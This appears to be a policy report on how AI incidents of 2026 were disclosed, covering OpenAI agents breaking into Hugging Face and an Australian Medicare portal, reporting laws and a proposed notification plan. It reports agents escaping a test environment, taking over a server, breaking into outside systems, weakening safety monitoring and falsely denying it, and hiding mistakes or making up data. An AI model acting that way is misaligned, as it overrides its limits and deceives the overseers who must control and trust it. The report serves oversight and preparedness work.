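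Safety filters on other companies' models slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to an open Chinese model running on its own computers, and estimated that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any OpenAI data. OpenAI did not yet know that the intruder was its own. Three days later, staff at the two companies compared notes and found that they had been tracking the same stolen credentials.

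OpenAI says it did not find evidence that its own agents were involved in the break-in until 20 July, nine days after it began. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. The Tom's Hardware headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* could suggest instead that OpenAI knew all along and kept quiet. The times of OpenAI's internal alerts come from its own records, although it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the key findings.

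### What OpenAI told the public, and when

In the headline of its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was partnering with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation". OpenAI disclosed only further down that its own models had caused the incident. It did so plainly and named one of the models, but it also encouraged security teams to apply for access to its hacking models. In the early-disclosure experiments described earlier, a company gained less from confessing when people noticed that it was trying to persuade them.

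Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July it published seven further points alongside Hugging Face's 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) likened to a science fiction novel.

OpenAI had called its most capable model in the incident "pre-release", which misleadingly suggested that customers would soon be using it. It later corrected this, explaining that it had never meant to release the model. It also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on other companies' services, and said it would continue to notify the owners of those services.

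OpenAI added that it had not so far found any other activity as severe. That may still be true, since the Australian breach was smaller. But that breach had happened more than five weeks before the statement, and OpenAI had not found it. The statement was carefully worded, but a reader could easily have taken it as an all-clear when the search was still unfinished.

### The signals before July

OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

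In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July another alert led responders to an internal server that agents had taken over. Responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

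OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board the team had seen in May, or understand what it meant. Valencia's control room had a similar problem with the email about the ravine, in that someone had the information but the people making the decision did not. OpenAI would probably have prevented the break-in if it had kept the tests stopped after 5 July.

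OpenAI has since begun to define the levels of severity at which staff must escalate a problem, and to decide who may stop a test and who arranges to notify affected parties. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the person on call doesn't respond. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after learning the signs of the incident, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the monitoring would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

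### The wiki incident and the published lists

In early September, Reuters reported on another incident, involving a German wiki. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but kept it secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The company acknowledged the incident on X only after the Reuters story appeared. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI did not immediately explain the delay to Reuters.

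OpenAI's defence was that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. This has some merit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, noted that even the European code OpenAI had signed set no deadline for this kind of event. But in July, also without a standard, OpenAI had disclosed a much more embarrassing incident within two days of detecting it. By then, though, the victim had already published its account and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so silence would have been difficult.

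On 17 September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents and published six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

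A list of incidents published months later comes too late to warn anyone, but it helps researchers see which kinds of misbehaviour recur. It also makes a company that publishes its failures look worse than one that doesn't, so the number of known cases isn't a fair way to rank developers.

### The Australian Medicare portal

While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent broke into the system behind a public website with statistics on the subject. The website belonged to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

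| Date in Australia | Days | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent breaks in |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff see the email |
| 15 September | 88 | They confirm the weakness and notify the national signals agency |
| about 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office hears of it |
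| 22 September | 95 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | 97 | The Prime Minister tells the public |

(Some reports give the date of the breach as 18 June, because it was between 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia and still the previous day in Europe and America.)

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took 14 to announce it. For the last 43 days, or 44 percent of the total, OpenAI knew about the breach but the public did not. The largest part of the delay came before anyone had noticed a problem, whereas in Valencia most of it came from officials arguing over what to do.

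Australia's security agencies had not noticed it either. Hugging Face detected its intruder and could tell the public itself, but Australians would probably have learned nothing if OpenAI had not searched what it described as billions of past runs.

OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws largely on the Guardian's reporting. CERC advises organisations in this position to say at once what they know and what they are still checking. The wait is harder to excuse because the eventual notice was only five paragraphs long. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said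 that Altman had not mentioned the breach.

### Fourteen days inside the government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, still Wednesday morning in San Francisco, in an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a "security vulnerability" and read some internal files, but that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records. An employee skimming the inbox could have mistaken the email for a routine bug report.

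Staff checked the public inbox once a day, but nobody picked up OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The cybersecurity team began testing the reported flaw on Monday, after the weekend, and confirmed it on Tuesday. Testing the report was sensible, since a public inbox must attract plenty of false ones, but much of what the team needed to know was in OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived.

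The briefing made a large difference. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that until then officials had been unsure what the agent had done, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Two days later, after a phone call with Altman, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York. If someone at Services Australia had phoned OpenAI on 11 September, the public might have learned of the breach more than a week earlier.

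Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. Both criticisms are fair, though his government accounted for two of the fourteen weeks.

The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had some reason to worry, because the company published its six other cases on 17 September, in the middle of those two weeks. The two sides seem not to have agreed in advance who would speak first or what each would say. A joint information centre would be excessive for an incident of this size, but staff would not have had to worry if the two sides had shared a draft and agreed on a release time.

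The government told the public that it had closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and found no sign that the agent had reached personal information. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive". *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) described the portal as containing private information, but said the agents had not accessed individual medical records. Most Australians use Medicare, so a headline about a Medicare hack could easily have frightened people about their own files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have compromised three other government systems, so officials had a second uncertainty to explain.

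OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had admitted its initial responses "fell short".

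Albanese also announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Governments have to be able to investigate this, but a developer that expects prosecution may have its lawyers review every sentence of its next notice, delaying it when speed matters most.

### Withholding dangerous details

In each of these incidents, OpenAI published less than people wanted to know. The information a developer withholds can include both details that could help an attacker and details that are merely embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell them apart, and the developer has an incentive to blur the difference.

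On 21 July OpenAI did not name the software whose flaw had let its agents onto the internet. This was reasonable, because OpenAI had told the maker privately and was still helping to repair the flaw. One of the questions Fortune reported three days later was how the agents had rationalised their behaviour. Answering it would have given an attacker little help, but OpenAI did not answer it until a month later, when it published excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

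In the same August report, OpenAI referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1". It said it had found no harm there beyond the misuse of a single user's account. If that is correct, the company's other customers did not need to take any action, but they have only OpenAI's statement to rely on.

Whether to publish a flaw depends mostly on whether defenders or attackers can act faster. Publishing helps defenders if they need the details to protect themselves and can do so within hours. It mainly helps attackers if a repair will take weeks but an attack takes only an afternoon. Notifying defenders privately avoids the problem as long as there are few enough of them to contact and they all keep quiet.

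In October, researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. Nobody could privately notify the owners of that many sites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but word had already leaked. Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

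Staying silent after such a leak protects very little, because attackers know where to look while most site owners don't know to prepare to install an update. Developers could at least tell owners when to expect the fix and which services to restrict until then, without describing the flaw. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. That may be because owners acted quickly, or because the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared.

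The argument for secrecy is stronger when a repair takes years. In early December 2026 US officials urged organisations to switch to newer encryption sooner, because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption they use now. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

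Replacing encryption is slow and expensive, and organisations are being asked to hurry because of evidence they can't see. Anthropic published its other cryptographic findings on 30 November, so a panel of cryptographers could examine them and report that they did not break the US standards for newer encryption. Nobody outside a small circle can say whether the secret findings are a threat. People also heard in a single week that one AI discovery about encryption was no threat and that another was a reason to hurry, which made it easy to confuse the two.

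Secrecy may not last in any case. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If other people's models can find the same weakness, withholding it only gives organisations time to make the switch, and the useful question is how long they need.

The public usually does not need the details that an attacker wants. Hugging Face's users could replace their tokens without knowing how the intruder had got in. Advising the public is harder when the advice itself would reveal those details, for example if officials told people to stop using one particular app.

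### If the public had needed to act at once

None of the AI-related incidents of 2026 described here required an alert to every phone. The attacks on water systems came closest, because some towns issued boil-water advisories, though AI's role in those attacks is unclear.

An emergency would probably shorten some of the delays, so it would be wrong to take the government's 14 days as a forecast. Services Australia received a message about a flaw in a statistics website, with no sign that patients' records were at risk, and handled it at an ordinary pace. Officials would not have waited over a weekend if they had read that an agent was switching off hospital equipment.

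Other delays would stay the same however serious the incident was. OpenAI's email sat in an unwatched inbox for 36 hours, which is longer than some entire emergencies, and a more urgent email would have waited just as long because nobody would have seen it. A developer also can't report what it hasn't detected, and detection took eight days in one case and up to 54 in the other. People would notice visible harm, such as a blackout, much sooner, but the developer might still need days to discover that its own agent caused it.

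Weekends made things worse. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests more than five hours after the first alert. In that time, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

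The public first learned of the three best-known incidents from Hugging Face, Reuters and the Australian Prime Minister, rather than from the developer. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they became well known partly because someone else broke the news. But they are a reason for governments not to assume in their planning that the company that knows the most will be the first to tell the public.

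These incidents provide almost no evidence about how people would respond. Australians didn't need to do anything. Hugging Face's users were advised to replace their tokens, and the company may be able to count how many did so in the days after 16 July. That figure, if published, would be one of the first measurements of how many people follow advice about an attack by an AI agent.

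## Laws, official plans and exercises: who must tell whom

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California's AI safety law did not require the company to tell even the state. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

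The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to a government office, but not to tell the public during an incident. Some older laws do require public warnings, but mostly from someone other than the developer.

### What counts as an incident

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it shares some key definitions with California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

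The California and New York laws cover "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which both states define as the same four events. The table follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
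| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm that results from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

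Nobody at Hugging Face died or was injured, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. The agents escaped from a sealed test, so the last row arguably applied. But the developer would first have to decide that its agents had used deception and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it has an obvious incentive to decide otherwise.

The definition also leaves out much of what people would call an AI emergency. An attack on a city's waterworks in which hackers personally steered an AI system would probably fall outside it, whatever the damage, because a human was overseeing the model. So would the use of a cloned voice to direct flood victims to the wrong bridge. The release of a germ made with a model's expert help could count, but only after it had harmed people.

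Three of the four events that count as critical safety incidents require harm that has already happened. Both laws set a faster deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but that deadline applies only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer learns that its agent has taken over a hospital's drug pumps and that no patient has been harmed yet. Unless the agent had deceived the developer, the duty to report might not begin until a patient was hurt. Most developers would presumably phone the hospital anyway, though these laws would not require them to.

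### Deadlines and recipients

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Article 73 separately covers incident reporting for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to run critical infrastructure. That article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone its rules for those systems.

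| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, or for the 24-hour notice an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
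| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread violation, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The national authority that supervises the product market | None required |

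Even the shortest of these deadlines is long for a fast-moving incident. Twenty-four hours is about eight times the delay in Valencia, and a US nuclear plant has about 30 minutes to do the same job. The deadlines also start late. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach would not have counted. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which at least discourages a company from waiting until its investigation is complete.

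Who receives the report may matter as much as when it arrives. California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters and can alert the public itself. New York chose a financial regulator, which would have to contact an emergency agency before anyone could warn the public. For the 24-hour notice, developers in both states must decide which authority is appropriate, which could be difficult for a company whose agent is running in several cities.

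Developers and members of the public can already send reports to California confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but sets no deadline for the review. A report could therefore arrive on time and wait over a weekend, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

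One New York provision would have helped in that case. It requires large developers to give the state the names and details of three contacts, a main one and two substitutes, who answer questions from government bodies. An official who receives a puzzling report will then know whom to call, although the law does not require the contacts to answer at night.

The European code includes the principle that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident. Zhang and colleagues thought this would encourage companies to share information quickly. A prosecutor could still use the facts in a report.

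### What the public may see

Californians and New Yorkers can't use public records laws to obtain these incident reports. California officials may pass them to legislators, the governor and other agencies, but companies may first redact what they consider trade secrets, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because companies may report more freely if journalists can't read the reports. The exemption only prevents the public from demanding the documents, and doesn't stop officials from warning people.

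Both states will instead produce yearly reports that combine incidents and leave out names. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a page that tracks reports agencies owe the legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Until then, outsiders have little way to know whether any developer has filed a report, let alone on time.

New York's RAISE Act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, except for statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. An honest holding statement that later proves incomplete should therefore be safe, but a false all-clear might not be. A large developer that breaks this rule or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Act sets no penalty for failing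 to warn the public.

### Older laws that require public warnings

Under federal drinking water rules, a US water supplier must warn its customers within 24 hours of learning about a problem that could seriously harm their health after short exposure. This applies whether the problem came from a burst pipe or an AI-driven attack. Similarly, European data protection law requires an organisation to tell people when a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk.

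Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. It requires councils, police forces, fire services and other local responders to maintain arrangements to warn the public if an emergency is likely or has happened. Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting communications or supplies of money, water or energy. A large AI incident could easily fit this definition, but a duty to maintain arrangements is weaker than a duty to send a warning by a certain time.

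These laws already apply to AI incidents because they depend on the harm, whatever its cause. But the duty falls on organisations that may know very little. If an agent interfered with a town's pumps, the utility would have to warn its customers, though it might know only that the pumps were malfunctioning. The developer might know exactly what the agent was doing, but its duty, if it had one, would be to tell a government office. Neither New York's law nor California's requires the developer to tell the utility, unless the utility is the appropriate authority for an urgent notice.

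### Proposals to change the law

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI itself called in August 2026 for California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state published recommendations, which are not law, to expand incident reporting, require companies to have verified ways to shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

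Wider reporting would help if it covered incidents before anyone got hurt. A power to order shutdowns would give officials a new reason to speak to the public, because millions of people and some hospitals might lose a service at once. Users who didn't know the state had ordered the shutdown could mistake it for an attack. None of the measures the governor highlighted deals with how officials would explain a shutdown.

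The United States has no comparable national law. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the bills before Congress have not passed, so neither legally requires developers to warn people. Australia is still planning its AI law.

### What developers promise

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks that describe, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act does not require these frameworks to cover how a company would inform the public.

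The frameworks that companies wrote before these laws took effect dealt mainly with informing governments. In the September 2025 version of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with government authorities if one of its models posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but it stated no similar aim to inform the public. OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 goes further, but it covers publishing information about incidents, not warning people about them.

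A company also has to decide when an internal problem has become an emergency. In their RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation among companies. OpenAI has since begun to define its own levels, but if each company uses a different scale, an official who hears that an incident is "level 3" will not know how serious it is.

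### American, British and Chinese plans

A directive that President Obama issued in 2016 sets the basic division of work for cyber incidents in the United States. The FBI leads the investigation, while the Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect their systems. For the most serious incidents, the agencies form a group that also coordinates what they tell the public. But federal officials generally let the affected organisation decide how to notify the public, unless the government has a significant interest in making its own statement.

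That is sensible when a retailer has lost its customers' data, but in an AI incident the affected organisation may be a small hospital that knows less than the developer or the FBI. If the agent has broken into hundreds of organisations, the public could get hundreds of partial accounts. The directive allows federal officials to speak in such a case but does not require them to by any particular time.

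The British guidance is more practical. Government Communications, the profession responsible for public sector messages, gives much the same advice as the CDC on training spokespeople and drafting messages in advance. It also tells organisations to keep contact details for out-of-hours decision-makers and to suspend scheduled social media posts as soon as a crisis begins. It warns spokespeople never to say "no comment", because people will assume they are hiding something. If the Cabinet Office's crisis committee meets, departments coordinate with the Prime Minister's office on what they tell the media.

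The guidance does not mention AI, though most of it would work for any cause. Its weaknesses are more general. It advises communicators to protect their organisation's "brand" and inform people, but those aims conflict when an official has made a mistake. Its sample daily schedule runs from 5:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., which suits a long flood better than an AI agent that spreads overnight, although the guidance also asks for on-call staff. Its main example is the collapse of Monarch Airlines, which left 110,000 passengers abroad. Officials knew exactly who needed help, and they prepared a website, a call centre, airport posters and scripts.

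China has gone further in naming AI as a possible source of emergencies. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. A national standards committee issued separate guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. As Zhang and colleagues described, these guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work of managing them into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

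Zhang and colleagues found, however, that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes, and that measures to prepare for catastrophes remain underdeveloped. Their proposals focus on prevention, which they compared to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

China's general Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, requires the governments handling an emergency to give the public prompt and accurate information. It also forbids anyone from fabricating or spreading false information about the emergency. This ban might reduce rumours, but it might also discourage people from passing on early reports that officials haven't confirmed, some of which will be true.

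### The case for an Australian plan

Australia's National AI Plan assigns AI incidents to the country's existing crisis framework. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a policy charity, argued that this could leave officials relying on arrangements for cyber incidents. Those arrangements cover threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and data. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, no computer has been attacked, and the cybersecurity minister may be the wrong person to lead.

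They recommended a separate plan that would introduce AI companies and data centre operators to emergency managers in advance and settle who may order a service to pause. They didn't discuss who would tell the public, or how. Settling who leads matters here too, because officials who don't know who is in charge will struggle to choose a spokesperson.

Grundy and Sadler's argument is stronger for incidents that begin with a disease or with a model copying itself than for the Medicare breach. An agent reading internal government files is a fairly clear breach of confidentiality, so the cyber arrangements should have suited it. Officials still took two weeks to announce it, and a better category would not have made anyone check the inbox sooner.

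### Research proposals

Researchers have written several proposals for handling AI emergencies, most of which focus on detecting and stopping the AI system. The twelve recommendations in Somani and colleagues' summary include better tests, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and faster containment, but none is about informing the public.

None of the ten recommendations in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), is about telling the public. They include regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors inside companies, emergency drills and a hotline with experts in AI and national security. The hotline would carry information from insiders to the government, but it could still make public warnings faster, because an engineer who sees something alarming would know whom to call.

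Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposed three classes of response to more extreme cases. In the mildest, operators isolate the AI system or trigger an automatic kill switch. In the next, governments shut down parts of the network and deny the AI system computing power. In the most severe, they shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The main parts of his framework are containment, neutralising the threat, recovery and making society more resilient, and they do not include public communication.

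This omission matters because the response itself would endanger people. Someone who depends on a home ventilator would need to know about a deliberate power cut beforehand, and phone alerts might stop working soon after the cut. But an announcement could also reach the AI system and give it time to copy itself elsewhere. Officials would have to decide how much notice to give, and it would be much better to debate that before an emergency.

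Chatham House, a London research institute, focused more on what people would believe. It suggested that government AI safety institutes could become trusted public authorities on AI, especially when people distrust the industry. It also recommended that governments jointly investigate the causes of a crisis, make independent evidence available, and use table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency, to practise explaining a crisis.

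Polls that found scientists more trusted than politicians on AI give some support to using these institutes. However, most people have probably never heard of an AI safety institute, and an emergency is a bad time to introduce one. Chatham House was also mainly concerned with persuading governments to cooperate after a crisis. A message that persuades governments by presenting the crisis as a shared international threat would not tell families what to do that evening.

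### Exercises

Exercises could show whether any of these plans would work, but published results on public messages are hard to find. In 2024 CISA held two table-top exercises on AI security incidents, the first with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It drew on both for a playbook it published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and agencies can share information, but it doesn't report how the participants performed.

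In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs hour-long role-playing exercises about AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with serious international consequences. This tests communication well because the officials may already have told the public that the video is real. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides about this work, describes the exercise but not how participants handled it.

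Brennen included communication among nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should cover. She also advised organisations to decide, before using an AI system, what they will do with it while they investigate a failure, since finding the cause can take weeks. That would also help a spokesperson, who could truthfully say on the first day, for example, "we have switched it off while we investigate".

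According to the British guidance, talking through a plan is cheap and can expose disagreements about who does what, but it doesn't test how staff behave under pressure. A live rehearsal does test this, but it costs much more. For an AI incident, a useful rehearsal might begin with a vague email from a developer in the middle of the night, and the organisers could time how long the first accurate message takes to reach the public.

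## A proposed communication plan for AI developers

The plan below is a proposal for how an AI developer should tell governments, affected organisations and the public about a fast-moving incident. Nobody has tried it. Some of its rules are based on earlier emergencies, and others on judgement alone.

The nearest existing model for this plan is OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties take longer, and the article gives no deadline for them. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would both have been complex cases, so the framework is least strict about the incidents outsiders most need to know about.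 OpenAI says it may issue a notice before an investigation ends, whereas this plan would require it to do so.

### Four levels

The NRC's *Emergency Classification* gives each class of nuclear emergency a purpose. An alert gets staff ready and keeps outside authorities informed, while a general emergency triggers protective actions that officials chose beforehand. According to *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, a guide from Louisiana's emergency management office (GOHSEP), the public doesn't need to do anything in the two mildest classes. A scale for AI incidents could also specify in advance who will be told about each class of incident.

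| Level | Triggers | Whom the developer notifies | Whom it warns | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal event | An agent tries to get round a control, or coordinates with other agents without permission, but stays inside the company's systems | On-call staff, and outside evaluators within a day | Nobody | An entry in a regular list |
| 2. Breakout | An agent reaches the internet or an outside system without permission, with no sign of a break-in | A government contact and the system's owner, within a day | Nobody | A short account within six business days |
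| 3. Intrusion | An agent, or someone using the model, breaks into another organisation; someone steals a model's weights; or an agent keeps running after staff try to stop it | A staffed government line and the affected organisations, within 45 minutes | Customers and users who can protect themselves | A holding statement within four hours |
| 4. Public danger | The system threatens lives, an essential service, or large numbers of people's devices or accounts | The same, with a request to contact alerting authorities | Everyone at risk, jointly with the government | A holding statement within one hour |

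Staff can check most of these triggers in a log or hear about them from a victim. Vaguer thresholds are easier to dispute. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, Fortune (2026) reported an expert's view that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's risk policy, the models had reached its "critical" level. But the policy's wording was loose enough to dispute that, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about it.

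If staff can't tell which of two levels applies, they should use the higher one until they can rule it out. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its experiments. It expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Under this plan, the escape onto the internet that an OpenAI team saw in late May 2026 would have been level 2, and a government would have heard about it about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Medicare breach would have been level 3, and none of OpenAI's known incidents would clearly have reached level 4. This test favors the plan because the triggers were written with the benefit of hindsight.

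The Level 2 trigger may be too sensitive. Fried and Sabin described agents that uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files. That meets the trigger, but it isn't urgent enough to wake an official. A written message is enough at this level, provided a person acknowledges it. If officials start getting dozens of these messages a week, they and the developers should narrow the trigger.

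### The timetable

The clock starts with the first alert or report that points to a trigger, not with the end of the investigation.

| Step | Limit | Delay seen before | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a level | 30 minutes | OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June | OpenAI's present rule for pausing experiments |
| Phone the government and affected organisations | 15 minutes more | 29 days from OpenAI recording the Medicare breach to its email | Nuclear plants |
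| First holding statement | 1 hour at level 4, 4 hours at level 3 | Two days from OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Airlines, adjusted by judgement |
| Updates on the first day | Hourly at level 4, every 4 hours at level 3 | Seven days between OpenAI's first two statements on Hugging Face | Judgement |
| Correction | 15 minutes after finding the error | 38 minutes to reach phones in Hawaii | Judgement |
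| Full report | 30 days | 36 days after OpenAI's first statement, with no date promised | Aviation and CrowdStrike |

The plan's 15-minute limit for phone calls comes from nuclear plants, which must also notify the NRC within an hour. The plan gives AI staff twice as long as plant operators to choose a level, because the logs of many agents are harder to read than a gauge. The limit for phone calls stays the same because a call takes no longer at an AI company.

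OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, and another day's delay would probably have done little harm. But staff who find an old break-in don't know at first whether it is over.

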